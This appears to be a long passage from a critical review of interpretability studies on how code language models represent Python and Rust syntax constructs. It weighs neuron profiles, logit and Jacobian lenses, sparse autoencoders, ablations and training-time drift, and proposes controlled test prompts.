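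Wilam attributes most of the failures, including those of `BinOp` and `Assign`, to the tokenizer, which merges symbols with their neighbours. For binary operations, a simpler explanation is that Python has 13 binary operators, and `+` and `*` are different tokens even when the tokenizer merges nothing. The shares support this. Eleven of the 19, including the 0.250 for `BinOp`, are exact multiples of one eighth, and Wilam builds the prompts for each construct from eight structural variants in equal numbers. If the operator varies across the variants and two of the eight use the same one, the share is 0.250. He also formats every prompt with Black, which puts spaces around most binary operators, so merging should be rare.

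(Strictly, the first token of `a + b` is `a`. But variable names differ far too much between prompts to produce a share of 0.250, so Wilam probably read binary operations at the operator.)

If this explanation is right, `BinOp` fails largely because of how Wilam defined his inventory. Python's parser has a separate node for each operator, such as `Add` or `Sub`, and he grouped these under `BinOp`. If he had treated "binary operation with a minus sign" as its own construct, it would have one token in most prompts. He explains `BoolOp`, where the token is `and` or `or`, and `UnaryOp`, where it is `not`, `~` or `-`, in much the same way.

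Wilam computed profiles for the failed constructs but doesn't interpret them. When he reweighted the prompts to represent a different mixture of code, the profile of `BinOp` changed direction more than any other. The cosine between its old and new profiles was 0.692, compared with a median of 0.910. Random variation between prompts can't fully explain this change, because the agreement between two independent draws was at least 0.742 for every construct, with `UnaryOp` the lowest. A list of "`BinOp` neurons" from these data would depend heavily on the mixture of programs.

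Differences between tokens also affect models' outputs. In *TokDrift*, Li and colleagues rewrote programs without changing their meaning, for example by adding optional spaces, and gave both versions to nine models for bug fixing, summarisation and translation. When the tokens changed, the largest Qwen model in the study went from a correct to an incorrect answer, or the reverse, in 6.09% of cases on average. Adding spaces after operators in Java lowered the models' mean accuracy from 49.74% to 46.84%, and the 8-billion-parameter Llama's accuracy from 43.15% to 34.88%. *TokDrift* traces the problem to the early layers. These models evidently don't reduce all spellings of an operator to the same internal state, so a profile that compares different tokens will include some of this difference.

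### Contrasts that could isolate these constructs

The remedy is to change either the token or its grammatical role while keeping the other the same. The following designs are proposals.

For assignments, the obvious pair is `x = 1` and `f(x=1)`. As written, the two probably contain different tokens, since "=" follows a space in the first and a letter in the second. Black would restore this difference even if the researcher removed it by hand. It is therefore better to vary role and spacing independently, which Python allows:

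| | With spaces | Without spaces |
|---|---|---|
| Assignment | `x = 1` | `x=1` |
| Keyword argument | `f(x = 1)` | `f(x=1)` |

A neuron for assignments should respond to both cells in the top row and neither in the bottom row. If a neuron responds to a column instead, it is tracking the token. The test needs both columns because programmers rarely write `f(x = 1)`, and Li and colleagues' results suggest that unusual spacing changes a model's behaviour. Default values such as `lambda x=1: x` would again control for the open parenthesis.

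The minus sign provides a similar pair for binary operations, since `a - b` is a `BinOp` and `-b` is a `UnaryOp`. Python distinguishes them by what comes before the sign, because only a binary minus follows a complete operand. A neuron could distinguish them on simple prompts by detecting whether the previous token is a word. Comparing `result - b` with `return -b` rules this out, because both have a word before the minus sign, but `return` is a keyword and can't be an operand. The prompts should also vary the operand before a binary minus, as in `f(x) - b` and `x[0] - b`.

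If each operator were its own construct, researchers could test whether the model represents `BinOp` as a unit. They could check whether the neurons for binary minus overlap more with those for binary plus, which shares its role, or with those for unary minus, which shares its token. Wilam compares the two `for` tokens with the `for` of comprehensions in the same way. A larger overlap between the two binary operators would be the first neuron-level evidence in his framework that the model treats them as one construct.

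Neither contrast tests whether the model knows where a binary operation begins and ends. That requires expressions in which the grouping changes. In the following expressions, "yes" means that `a` and `b` are the two operands of one `BinOp` node:

| First operator | Second operator `*` | Second operator `-` |
|---|---|---|
| `&` | `x & a * b`: yes | `x & a - b`: yes |
| `-` | `x - a * b`: yes | `x - a - b`: no |
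| `*` | `x * a * b`: no | `x * a - b`: no |

Every expression has three names and two `BinOp` nodes, so a neuron that detects the presence of binary operations can't separate them. `x - a * b` and `x * a - b` contain the same names and operators but have opposite answers. A neuron that uses only the second operator could classify at most four of the six expressions correctly, and one that uses only the first could classify at most five. The middle row is the most informative because the grouping changes while the first operator stays the same.

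The read site for this test has to come after the whole expression. At `b` in `x * a - b`, the operation may not be complete, because `** 2` might follow. A line break shows that it is complete, as does a closing bracket if the expression is inside brackets. Allen-Zhu and Li's probing results also support reading near the end of a node. Some tokenizers merge a line break with the punctuation before it, so reading at the end still depends somewhat on the tokenizer. Ending every line with a name makes such merges less likely.

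One could add neutral lines after the expression and measure neuron activations again at the end of each line to distinguish neurons that respond to the construct from those that keep a record of it. Neurons that signal the completion of an operation should become inactive, and those that remain active encode that an operation occurred.

Such tests could reuse the prompts Wilam released for all 188 constructs, including the 19 that failed, and his code for recording the model's activations. He mentions two possible alternatives, a later token of the construct and a read site that doesn't depend on the token, but has not measured how much the results change with another read site. Moving the read site would require recording the activations again. Assignments and binary operations would also need new out-of-role prompts, including some with keyword arguments and unary operators.

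## Reading constructs through the vocabulary or through learned features

The contrasts proposed for assignments and binary operations require the researcher to choose a construct first. Other methods start from the activations. Some translate an activation into words from the model's vocabulary, and others split it into features that a second network has learned, which the researcher doesn't have to name in advance.

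### Turning an activation into a list of tokens

To predict the next token, a model applies a normalisation and an output matrix to the residual stream after the last layer. The *logit lens*, which the blogger nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, applies the same two operations after an earlier layer. If $h_\ell$ is the residual stream after layer $\ell$ and $u_v$ is the column of the output matrix for token $v$, then

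$$\text{score}_v = \operatorname{norm}(h_\ell) \cdot u_v.$$

Sorting the scores gives a ranked list of tokens, which often includes readable words.

The output matrix has one column per vocabulary entry, so the list can't contain anything else. Suppose a model marks assignments by adding a direction $d$ with strength $c$ to the residual stream. Leaving out the normalisation, this changes the score of each token $v$ by $c\,(d \cdot u_v)$. What the lens shows then depends on where $d$ happens to point:

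| $d \cdot u_v$ is largest for | The list shows |
|---|---|
| a related word | something like `assign` |
| tokens that can come next | a line break, for example |
| no token in particular | nothing recognisable |

Even a related word can be ambiguous. "List comprehension" is unlikely to be a single vocabulary entry, and `list` could equally refer to an ordinary list or to the type of that name. A likely next symbol is even less informative, since a line break also follows `return x`. The third case, an unreadable list, is weak evidence that the model doesn't represent the construct, because later layers can still use $d$. A neuron may respond to $d$ whether or not it resembles a word.

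### English words during code translation

*How Programming Concepts and Neurons Are Shared in Code Language Models* (Kargaran, Liu and colleagues, 2025) applied the logit lens to CodeLlama 7B and Llama 3.1 8B while the models translated programs. The data cover seven languages, which form 21 pairs, and include 581 code snippets available in all seven. Each prompt has four example translations and a fifth snippet to translate. The paper took the ten highest-scoring tokens at every layer and looked them up in an English word list and in lists of keywords and built-in names from 22 programming languages.

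In the first half of the layers, English words and programming keywords both have probabilities near zero. From about layer 15 of 32, their probabilities rise sharply and at first exceed that of the correct next token, which then overtakes them. English words are the most prominent, followed by the keywords of all programming languages together. Among individual programming languages, keywords from the language the model is translating into are the most prominent, followed by those from languages such as C++ and C#.

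This ranking partly reflects the length of the lists. English has by far the most words, and C++ and C# have some of the largest keyword sets. English words also appear among the top-ranked tokens in the early layers, where their probabilities are negligible, as one would expect if the list matched a large share of arbitrary tokens. The rise in probability after layer 15 is better evidence, because list length alone wouldn't cause a rise at a particular depth.

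The most interesting result for tokenless constructs is a single example in which a construct written only with a symbol does appear through related words. When CodeLlama translates Java into a Rust loop over a range, such as `for i in 0..10`, its middle layers decode to `interval`, `range` and `until` at the position of the `..`. None of these words is a keyword in either language.

The words could reflect the symbol rather than the construct. Rust also uses `..` to copy the remaining fields of a record, as in `Point { x: 1, ..p }`. If `range` appears there too, the model associates the word with the two dots. Kargaran and colleagues describe an earlier test with the same ambiguity. At commas in Python code, Llama 2's middle layers were closer to "and" than to "or" or "not". A comma can separate list items, arguments or dictionary entries, and "and" fits all of them.

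Kargaran and colleagues count how often a token from each of their keyword lists appears. They don't relate particular words to particular constructs, so they don't test whether words like `assign` or `loop` stand in for constructs. Their lists also mostly leave out symbols like "=". A direct test would compare the rank of `assign` at the `1` in `x = 1` and in `f(x = 1)`, with unrelated words of similar frequency as a baseline.

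Two other results from the study could reflect constructs that several languages share. In the second-to-last layer, a snippet's closest match was its translation about 90% of the time, but shared variable names might be enough to match them. The researchers also set to zero about 400 neurons per language, chosen because they are mainly active in one or two languages. In Llama 3.1, zeroing the Go neurons raised perplexity, a measure of prediction error, by 1.00 on Go and by at most 0.16 on any other language. Zeroing the Java neurons raised it by 0.07 on Java, 0.08 on C++ and 0.09 on JavaScript. Neurons that affect several languages might respond to common constructs, or just to common tokens such as braces and semicolons.

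### What a model can name and what it only uses

The logit lens assumes that a direction means the same in the middle of the network as at the end. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, correct for this with what they call the *Jacobian lens*. They measure how a small change to the activation at layer $\ell$ and position $t$ affects the residual stream near the end of the network at this and all later positions $t'$, and average over 1,000 prompts:

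$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\!\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right],\quad t' \ge t, \qquad \text{lens}(h_\ell) = \operatorname{softmax}\big(W_U \operatorname{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big).$$

Here $W_U$ is the output matrix. Setting $J_\ell$ to the identity gives the logit lens. Because the average includes later positions, the Jacobian lens lists words that the activation tends to make the model output next or later. This helps with constructs, because their names are rarely the next token in a program.

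The researchers applied it mainly to Claude Sonnet 4.5. In roughly the first third of the layers, the lists are mostly noise. Later lists often contain steps that appear in neither the prompt nor the answer. The example closest to a binary operation is `( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =`, which the researchers gave to the larger Claude Opus 4.5. At the last token, `21` reaches the top of the list first, `42` follows about 8% of the model's depth later, and `49` comes last. These are the values of the three nested operations, from innermost to outermost.

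A binary operation can therefore also appear through its value, and the values show how the model grouped the expression. Without the brackets, the expression would be `4 + 17 * 2 + 7` and the values would be 34, 38 and 45, so seeing `21` instead of `34` shows that the model added first. Reading the values avoids a weakness of the probes for operator precedence, which could succeed by detecting a bracket. The method works only when the operands are known numbers and the results are single tokens, so the lens has no value to show for `a + b * 2`. The value of an operation also isn't a representation of the `BinOp` node itself.

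By contrast, a model can evidently use a grammatical category without the lens showing its name. In one experiment, Sonnet 4.5 read a passage whose next word should be an adjective. When the model only had to supply the next word, it chose an adjective, but neither `adjective` nor `adj` appeared near the top of the lens's list at any position in the passage. When it was asked which part of speech comes next, adjective-related tokens appeared at three positions in the same passage. In another experiment, past-tense sentences moved a probe for tense by about six standard deviations, while `past` stayed far down the list.

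Removing the lens directions leads to a similar conclusion. At each position, Gurnee and colleagues removed the ten most active directions, except those for tokens the model was about to output. In the strongest version, performance on two-step reasoning fell to near zero, but the model's ability to judge whether English sentences were grammatical was essentially unaffected. Anthropic writes in its summary that the representations visible to the lens aren't involved in using correct grammar.

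None of these grammatical examples is a Python construct. If code works the same way, `assign` would be missing from the list while a model completes a program and would appear once someone asks what kind of statement a line is. Finding the word after asking would then show that the model can name the construct, but not how it represents assignments when it writes code.

### Names of more than one token

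The Jacobian lens still has one direction per vocabulary entry. Gurnee and colleagues note that it shows "prompt injection" as two separate tokens, which the reader has to connect, and that other concepts may be spread over many tokens or remain unreadable. Their *template lens* adds directions for longer words. For a word $w$, a language model writes short passages that end just before $w$ would appear. If $\mu_w$ is the average activation at the end of these passages, and $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ are the mean and covariance over the passages for all words, the direction is

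$$t_w = (\Sigma + \lambda I)^{-1}(\mu_w - \mu),$$

where $\lambda$ is a small constant. With about 12,700 common words, this lens displayed `blackmail` where the Jacobian lens gave only `black`. On 126 reasoning prompts, it recovered unspoken words of one to four tokens about equally well, while the Jacobian lens got much worse as the words grew longer.

Such a direction for "list comprehension" would identify contexts in which the model is about to write that phrase, as in a Python tutorial. The model rarely writes the phrase in the middle of `[x*x for x in xs]`, so the direction might be absent there even if the model represents the comprehension.

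The *oracle lens*, from the same paper, uses a second model to propose phrases for an activation instead of requiring a list of them. Training rewards this model when the phrases' directions together reconstruct the activation. In Claude Haiku 4.5, the phrases account for 31% of the variance on average, after rescaling. At `for k` in one program, the phrase is `, v in list(d.items(`, which continues the loop header. Before the `return` of a faulty function, the phrases include "delete keys while iterating", which describes the bug. Such commentary appeared mainly at periods, line breaks and other delimiters. Line breaks would therefore be a sensible place to look for descriptions of constructs, as they are for neurons that signal a completed node.

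Other methods describe an activation in free text, for example by inserting it into a prompt for the model itself to explain, or by training a separate model to answer questions about it. Gurnee and colleagues warn that these methods can produce claims with no basis in the activation. A further difficulty with code is that a decoder that knows Python could recover the tokens from an activation and infer the construct on its own, as a powerful probe can.

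### Features without names

A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is a small network that learns to rebuild activations from a large set of directions, using only a few at a time. In the notation of *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), it computes

$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f(x) + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

Here $x$ is the activation, $\sigma$ is a nonlinearity such as one that sets negative values to zero, and $\hat{x}$ is the reconstruction. Each entry of $f(x)$ is a *feature*, and the matching column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is its direction. There are many more features than coordinates in $x$. Training penalises both the reconstruction error and the use of many features, for instance with the loss

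$$\lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_k f_k(x).$$

Neither term refers to tokens or names, so a feature could correspond to a construct that lacks both. Researchers interpret the features afterwards. According to *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models* (2026), they either collect the inputs on which a feature is most active or intervene along its direction.

Gurnee and colleagues describe a feature that the vocabulary methods would miss, which represents the loop variable in a loop that counts down. They projected features through the Jacobian lens and used excess kurtosis to measure how far the scores concentrate on a few tokens. The loop-variable feature scores 0.3 and its top tokens have nothing to do with loops, whereas a feature for numeric limits scores 20.9 and its top tokens are forms of "limit". They report that syntax and other low-level bookkeeping dominate among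 low-scoring features. Most features score low, and even at the layer where the share is highest, only about 15% pass the threshold for alignment with the lens, not counting those that merely promote the next token.

The loop-variable feature is still only anecdotal evidence. Its description comes from an automatic label, and a feature that responds to a short name near a minus sign might receive the same label. The feature also concerns only one part of one kind of loop.

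The training loss also doesn't guarantee a feature for every construct a model represents. It favours directions that greatly reduce reconstruction error while keeping few features active. If a model marks an assignment by combining "this is an equals sign" with "no bracket is open", the SAE may learn these two features and none for assignment. Arora and colleagues list two further problems. In *feature splitting*, one concept is spread over several features, such as one for assigning numbers and another for assigning strings. In *absorption*, a general feature is inactive where a more specific one is active, so an assignment feature might not activate on `x = None`. The reconstruction is also imperfect, and no feature captures what it leaves out.

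### A feature labelled "assignments"

Neuronpedia, a website that publishes features with automatic labels, describes one in the small version of GPT-2 as "assignments or initializations in a programming context". It is active on 0.023% of tokens, or about 1 in 4,300. The tokens that it promotes most include:

| Kind | Tokens |
|---|---|
| equals signs and a related word | `========`, `===`, `equality` |
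| values | ` nil`, ` {}`, ` 0`, ` False`, ` NULL` |

The label fits these tokens, but so do simpler descriptions. All the values can follow an equals sign in some programming language, whether to assign a variable, pass a named argument or set a default, and most can also follow `return`. Lists of promoted tokens share the logit lens's limit because they describe a direction through the vocabulary. The page shows no text that activates the feature, so readers can't check the label there.

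Looking at examples may not show whether a feature responds to assignments or to the "=" token. Suppose a feature is equally active on every "=", and 95% of the equals signs in the text collection belong to assignments. The probability that ten random examples are all assignments is then $0.95^{10}$, or about 60%, and in that case a language model asked to label the feature would have no evidence against "assignments".

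The contrast between assignments and keyword arguments would again identify a feature for assignments, and adding `return` separates a feature for "=" from one for upcoming values:

| The feature responds to | `=` in `x = 1` | `=` in `f(x = 1)` | `return` in `return 1` |
|---|---|---|---|
| every "=" | active | active | inactive |
| places where a value comes next | active | active | active |
| assignments | active | inactive | inactive |

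The third row also needs a check for open brackets, and default values in a `lambda` would again be useful for this. Testing many assignments with different targets and values would reveal splitting and absorption. A feature that passes on `x = 1` but misses `x = None` or `total = a + b` covers only part of the construct.

Removing a feature can also show whether it represents "=", upcoming values, or the assignment. If it represents "=" or upcoming values, removing it should mainly affect the prediction of `1`. If it represents the assignment, removing its direction, including from later positions, should also make a line break less likely after `x = 1`. The effect should be smaller after `return 1`, where a line break is equally appropriate.

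*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful for Java Function Bug Detection?* (2025) also applies SAEs to code, but it uses them to look for bugs in functions, and a label for a whole function doesn't identify the constructs inside it.

### Features compared with neurons

If neurons describe a model's computation as well as features do, there is less reason to train an SAE. Arora and colleagues compared neurons and features in Llama 3.1 8B on English verb agreement. For example, after "The athlete that the managers like", the model should prefer "does" to "do". The nearest noun, "managers", is plural, so the model has to use the structure of the sentence to find the subject. This resembles finding which operands belong together in code, although the noun and verb endings are still visible in the tokens.

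They measured how much a set of components $C$ contributes by giving all others their average activations. Let $m$ be the difference in score between the correct and incorrect verb, for the full model $M$, for $C$ alone, or with every component averaged ($\varnothing$). Then

$$\text{faithfulness}(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}.$$

A value of 1 means $C$ alone reproduces the full model's preference. They also averaged $C$ itself, which should remove the preference if nothing important lies outside $C$.

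With a common method for ranking components, the sets of neurons still had to be somewhat larger than the sets of SAE features. A newer method, RelP, eliminated this difference. About 200 neurons were then enough for nearly perfect results on both measures, counting a neuron separately at each position.

How neurons were defined mattered more than whether circuits were built from neurons or features. Circuits of hidden units were about 100 times smaller than circuits of MLP output coordinates. The researchers suggest that hidden units are more meaningful because the nonlinearity acts on each one separately, while nothing ties the model's computation to individual output coordinates. In ordinary models, this supports the definition in Wilam's *Calibrated concept profiles* over the one in *CSP-Atlas*. The sparse model in *CSP-Atlas* may be an exception, because AbsTopK gives individual output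 coordinates a special role by setting some of them to zero.

Neurons are exact parts of the model and require no extra training. But a set of 200 neurons that controls one prediction might not contain a neuron for any grammatical unit. An SAE might combine several of these neurons into one feature that is easier to test, or it might divide the unit so that it is harder to find. The agreement results can't show which would happen for code.

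A fair comparison would test neurons and learned features on the same assignments and keyword arguments. It would select the best neuron and the best feature on one set of prompts and score them on another, because a dictionary with many more features than the model has neurons is more likely to contain a good match by chance. The held-out prompts should also include new variable names, values and spacing, so that neither can succeed by recognising a familiar token.

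## Whether the neurons matter and whether they persist across models and training

Wilam removed neurons that respond to a construct, first in Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and later in OpenCoder-1.5B, to test whether the model's predictions depend on them. Neither experiment covers assignments or binary operations.

### Removing neurons from one layer of Qwen

The experiment in *What, Where, and How* concerns concept-only neurons, which are active on a Python construct but not on its keyword elsewhere. A neuron here is one coordinate of an MLP block's output. Wilam set these neurons to zero in a single layer and recorded how the log probability of a target token changed, once on prompts with the construct and once on matched checker prompts. If $\delta$ is this change, the effect of removing a set $S$ is

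$$\Delta(S) = \delta_{\text{construct}}(S) - \delta_{\text{checker}}(S).$$

A construct passes if $\Delta(S)$ is negative and lower than the value for a random set of the same size. The checker prompts exclude neurons that matter just as much when the keyword is in a string or comment, and the random set controls for general damage.

| Construct | Neurons removed | Layer | Effect | Effect of random set | Verdict |
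|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `import` | 72 | 21 | −0.054 | −0.007 | passes |
| `try` | 473 | 20 | −0.053 | +0.066 | passes |
| `while` | 299 | 19 | −0.051 | +0.042 | passes |
| `assert` | 176 | 18 | −0.032 | +0.004 | passes |
| `def` | 86 | 20 | −0.018 | −0.009 | marginal |
| `for` | 44 | 21 | −0.015 | −0.001 | marginal |
| `break` | 362 | 19 | −0.032 | −0.066 | fails |

For `import`, −0.054 means that the target's probability falls by about 5% more with the construct than without it, for example from 50% to 47% while its probability on the checker prompts stays the same. A small effect is unsurprising, since the other 27 layers remain intact.

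The random sets are a bigger problem. The effects of the three largest random sets range from −0.066 to +0.066, a spread larger than any effect under test. The tests for `while` and `break` removed a similar number of neurons from the same layer, but their random sets had opposite effects. Different prompts may explain some of this difference, but Wilam gives only one random value per construct and no spread over repeated draws. `try` and `while` pass by a wide margin mainly because their random sets happened to have a positive effect; with the random value for `break`, both would fail. The results for `import` and `assert` are more convincing because their random sets had almost no effect. But the table shows the layer with the largest effect, and choosing the best of 28 layers can make noise look like an effect.

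Wilam calls the result a double dissociation, but that term usually requires two removals with opposite effects. Here that would mean also removing token-only neurons and finding that this harms predictions on the checker prompts more, a test he doesn't report. He also doesn't specify the target tokens, which matters because removing neurons for a loop should affect prediction of the colon at the end of its header much more than prediction of a variable name.

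He thinks `break` failed because it is rare, which makes the model rely on general context, so removing any large set of neurons does similar damage. But `break` is one of the six single statements, the group with the highest concept fractions in this model, so a high concept fraction doesn't guarantee that the neurons matter. Conversely, constructs with fewer than about 20 concept-only neurons showed no measurable effect, but linear probes could still detect them, so the model may represent them through many neurons that stay below the threshold.

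### Removing carriers from OpenCoder

In OpenCoder, Wilam removed much larger sets, the 7,373 hidden units in each construct's carrier set, which extend over all 24 layers. He measured the loss at *marked positions*, where the construct's grammar governs the next token. After `try`, for instance, there has to be a colon. Only 16 of the 169 constructs have such positions in their prompts. The first two rows below give the median increase in loss, in nats, beyond the average increase for random sets of the same size:

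| | After 4 billion tokens | After 84 billion | After 2 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median extra loss | 0.06 | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| 95% interval | 0.02 to 0.14 | 0.03 to 0.66 | 0.10 to 0.70 |
| Constructs above the random average | 12 of 16 | 14 of 16 | 14 of 16 |
| Constructs above all 320 random sets | 2 of 16 | 8 of 16 | 8 of 16 |

An extra loss of 0.40 nats means that the correct token's probability is about a third lower than after removing random neurons. The extra loss varies widely between constructs. For `try`, it is 5.95 nats, and removing the carriers lowered the typical probability of the correct token from 92% to below 1%. But for half of the constructs, removing at least one of the 320 random sets did as much damage as removing the carriers.

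In *Representational drift in a code model*, Wilam concludes that the model's reliance on the carriers grows until the end of training. The growth up to 84 billion tokens is fairly clear. After that, the median rises from 0.25 to 0.40, but the two intervals overlap almost completely and neither count of constructs changes.

The text of the two papers names five of the 16 constructs: the `for` and `async for` loops, `if`, `try` and `lambda`. A table in the released data has the full list. The other eleven can't include assignments or binary operations, which failed the entry check for the 169. They could include a comprehension, since comprehensions passed that check, but neither text mentions one. Strictly speaking, the `for` loop and the `if` statement have no dedicated token either, because their keywords also have another role. The experiment doesn't test whether the removal affects one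 role more than the other.

Comparison with a random set of neurons doesn't show that the damage is specific to the construct. Wilam reports that neurons belonging to many other carrier sets appear among the `for` loop's carriers at up to five times the rate expected by chance. Removing such neurons might harm predictions everywhere, and a random set contains fewer of them. A fairer comparison would remove another construct's carriers and check whether predictions after `try` worsen as much.

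It is also unclear at which token the neurons have their effect. Wilam selects the carriers for their activity at the construct's first token, but a loop's colon comes several tokens later. If he zeroed the neurons at every position, as the description suggests, zeroing a set could have an effect because of what its neurons do near the colon, even if their response to `for` plays no part.

The effect of removing carriers also depends on how activations are standardised. When Wilam selected carriers using one mean and spread per neuron, removing them raised the loss by 0.73 nats at the end of training, compared with 0.40 when he gave each neuron a separate mean and spread for each of 20 kinds of position. He expected this because the simpler method also selects neurons that are very active for reasons unrelated to the construct, and removing very active neurons does more damage. His preferred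 measure of response to a construct therefore doesn't pick out the neurons that most affect predictions for that construct.

### One ranking in two models

Even if a set of neurons matters in one model, another model may do the same job differently. Wilam ranked constructs by concept fraction in Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and in DeepSeek-Coder-V1-6.7B. The rank correlation between the two models was 0.638 for 58 Python constructs and 0.673 for 57 Rust constructs, where 1 means identical orders and 0 means unrelated ones. He concludes that the prediction task determines which constructs get neurons of their own.

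For Python, a much simpler regularity could explain the figure. In both models, node types such as `for` and `break` have much higher concept fractions on average than builtin names. Suppose that all 24 node types ranked above all 34 builtins in both models, and that the order within each group were random. The expected correlation would then be

$$\rho = \frac{34\,(17.5 - 29.5)^2 + 24\,(46.5 - 29.5)^2}{58\,(58^2 - 1)/12} \approx 0.73,$$

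where 17.5 and 46.5 are the average ranks of the two groups and 29.5 is the overall average. This is higher than the correlation he found. The models may therefore agree only that builtins score low, and not on which node types score high. The Rust result is better evidence, because the groups there have similar averages. A correlation within each group would settle the question for both languages.

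The two models also read the same prompts. If a construct's programs and its checkers happen to end very differently, both models will probably respond to that difference and give the construct a high concept fraction. Testing an untrained network would show how much of the ranking comes from the prompts, but Wilam doesn't include one.

### Different layers, or different thresholds

The construct-specific neurons seem to be concentrated at different depths in Qwen and DeepSeek. In Qwen, which has 28 layers, the concept fraction peaks around layer 19 for Python and layer 17 for Rust. In DeepSeek, which has 32, it peaks at layers 6 and 7 for both languages. Wilam describes this as a gap of 12 to 13 layers in both languages, but for Rust it is 10 to 11.

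The gap could reflect the way he counts active neurons. He had raised the threshold to 0.5 for these dense models, and he used that value in every layer of both. Suppose a neuron always responds twice as strongly to a construct as to its keyword elsewhere, and that activations grow with depth:

| Layer | With the construct | With the keyword elsewhere | Group at a threshold of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
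| 5 | 0.3 | 0.15 | none |
| 12 | 0.8 | 0.4 | concept-only |
| 20 | 1.6 | 0.8 | shared |

The neuron distinguishes the construct equally well in all three layers but counts as concept-only in just one. If a second model had activations twice as large, its layer 5 values would be 0.6 and 0.3, and the concept-only neuron would appear there instead. The two models would seem to process the construct in different layers, although only the scale of their activations differs. A threshold relative to each layer's usual activation would avoid this.

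Another weakness of DeepSeek's early peak is that the concept fractions for the six single statements in layers 6 and 7 may rest on a handful of neurons, since their sets are nearly empty until layers 10 to 12. Wilam notes that the peak shows where the signal is cleanest, not where most of the activity is, but a fraction based on two neurons out of four would also look very clean.

### Python and Rust in the same model

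The mean concept fraction is 2.91 times as high in Rust as in Python in Qwen, and 2.07 times as high in DeepSeek. Wilam again cites the ambiguity of Python's keywords as an explanation. In Qwen, the increase is largest for constructs that score low in Python, such as `return` (7.2 times) and `if` (4.4 times), while Rust's `use` scores lower than Python's `import`.

Much of the difference comes from the names each language provides, such as Python's builtins. Without them, the factor falls to about 1.7 in Qwen and 1.5 in DeepSeek. Ambiguity doesn't fully explain the rest, because some Rust keywords are ambiguous too. For example, `for` starts a loop, but it also appears in `impl Display for Point`, which doesn't involve a loop.

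Wilam also checked whether equivalent constructs in the two languages share neurons. For each of seven pairs, he divided the number of concept-only neurons in both sets by the size of the smaller set and averaged over layers:

| Pair | DeepSeek | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Iteration | 52.5% | 34.0% |
| Branching | 51.7% | 27.1% |
| Return | 50.3% | 17.7% |
| Type definition | 43.4% | 14.6% |
| Loop control | 33.0% | 28.9% |
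| Module import | 25.0% | 12.9% |
| Function definition | 14.9% | 3.8% |

He counts a pair as shared if it exceeds 10%, so all seven pairs pass in DeepSeek and six pass in Qwen. He writes that the passing pairs are well above this cutoff, but with a 15% cutoff, six would pass in DeepSeek and only four in Qwen.

These percentages are hard to interpret without a chance level. If the larger of two unrelated sets contained 30% of a layer's neurons, it would also contain about 30% of the smaller set. DeepSeek shares 1.94 times as much as Qwen on average, but this could be because its sets are larger. Comparing pairs that aren't equivalent, such as a Python loop and a Rust function, would provide a baseline.

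Keyword spelling fits the pattern of shared neurons better than block syntax does. Wilam suggests that Qwen treats `def` and `fn` differently because Python marks a function's body by indentation and Rust by braces, but loops differ in the same way and share the most neurons. Iteration, branching, return and loop control mostly use the same keywords in both languages, and in Qwen these four pairs share more neurons than the other three. In DeepSeek, type definitions are the only exception to this pattern. Some of the shared neurons may therefore respond to a keyword used as code rather than to the construct's function.

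### Syntax by layer in two other models

In *Neuron-Guided Interpretation of Code LLMs*, Yin, Gu and Shen (2025) studied how the representation of syntax varies by layer, using linear probes, which don't need a threshold for neurons. At every layer of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, they trained a classifier to predict which type of AST node a token belongs to, such as `FunctionDef` or `BinOp`. In both models, accuracy is highest in the earliest layers, falls to a minimum around layer 9 in Llama (about 28% of the way through) and layer 36 in Qwen (about 56%), and then recovers.

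Yin and colleagues conclude that the early layers mainly encode syntax and the middle layers encode meaning. Programs that solve the same problem in different languages have some of the most similar activations in the middle layers, which supports the second claim. The early peak in node-type classification is less informative, because a classifier can often predict the node type from the token alone. Yin and colleagues report no control task or untrained network to rule this out, and they don't report accuracy for binary operations separately.

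Their results support the idea that depth varies between models. But Wilam's peaks for the smaller Qwen model, at 61% to 68% of its depth, are close to where Yin and colleagues find syntax hardest to decode in the larger one. The two findings are compatible, since one concerns the proportion of selective neurons at the end of a program and the other what a classifier can read at every token. They do show that "the layer where syntax is" depends on the measurement. (Wilam cites this study as locating syntax in the early layers of a single model, which leaves out the second model and the recovery in later layers.)

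An ablation in the same study is relevant to how Wilam chooses neurons. Yin and colleagues looked for neurons specific to a programming language and tested them by the share of problems for which at least one of three generated programs worked. First, they used an existing method that considers only when neurons are active. Removing Llama's "Python neurons" lowered its score from 46.3% to 42.8% on Python, but from 40.9% to 26.0% on JavaScript. They then ranked neurons by

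$$\mathbb{E}\left[\,|a_n|\cdot\left|\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial a_n}\right|\,\right],$$

which multiplies a neuron's activation by how strongly the loss depends on it. With this selection, the Python score fell to 7.9%. Removing just 315 Go neurons lowered the Go score from 34.8% to 4.3% and left Python at 44.5%, whereas 315 random neurons left Go at 32.9%.

The second method has an advantage, because the gradient already estimates the effect of removing a neuron. It also isn't perfectly specific, since removing the new Python set reduced the JavaScript score to 9.2%. And these results concern neurons for languages rather than constructs. Still, the contrast suggests that activity alone, which Wilam uses, can be a poor guide to which neurons matter.

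### Carriers that keep changing

The neurons that carry a construct in a finished model could have carried it since early in training, or they could just be the ones carrying it when training stopped. Wilam tracked the neurons that carry 169 constructs across 35 checkpoints of OpenCoder. He borrows the term *representational drift* from neuroscience, where the neurons that carry a representation can change over weeks while an animal's behaviour stays the same.

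The model's behaviour settles early in training. Wilam tracked 24 losses at positions where the grammar forces or strongly suggests the next token. Fifteen fell between 4 and 84 billion training tokens. From then until 2 trillion tokens, 20 stayed flat, four rose and none fell.

The carriers, by contrast, were still changing at the last checkpoint for all 169 constructs. Late in training, about 46% of a construct's carriers left the set within 20,000 to 30,000 steps, or roughly a twentieth of pretraining. Two draws of prompts at the same checkpoint differed by 16%, which leaves 30 percentage points of real change. The corresponding figure was 40 points earlier in training, from 84 billion tokens on, so the change slowed.

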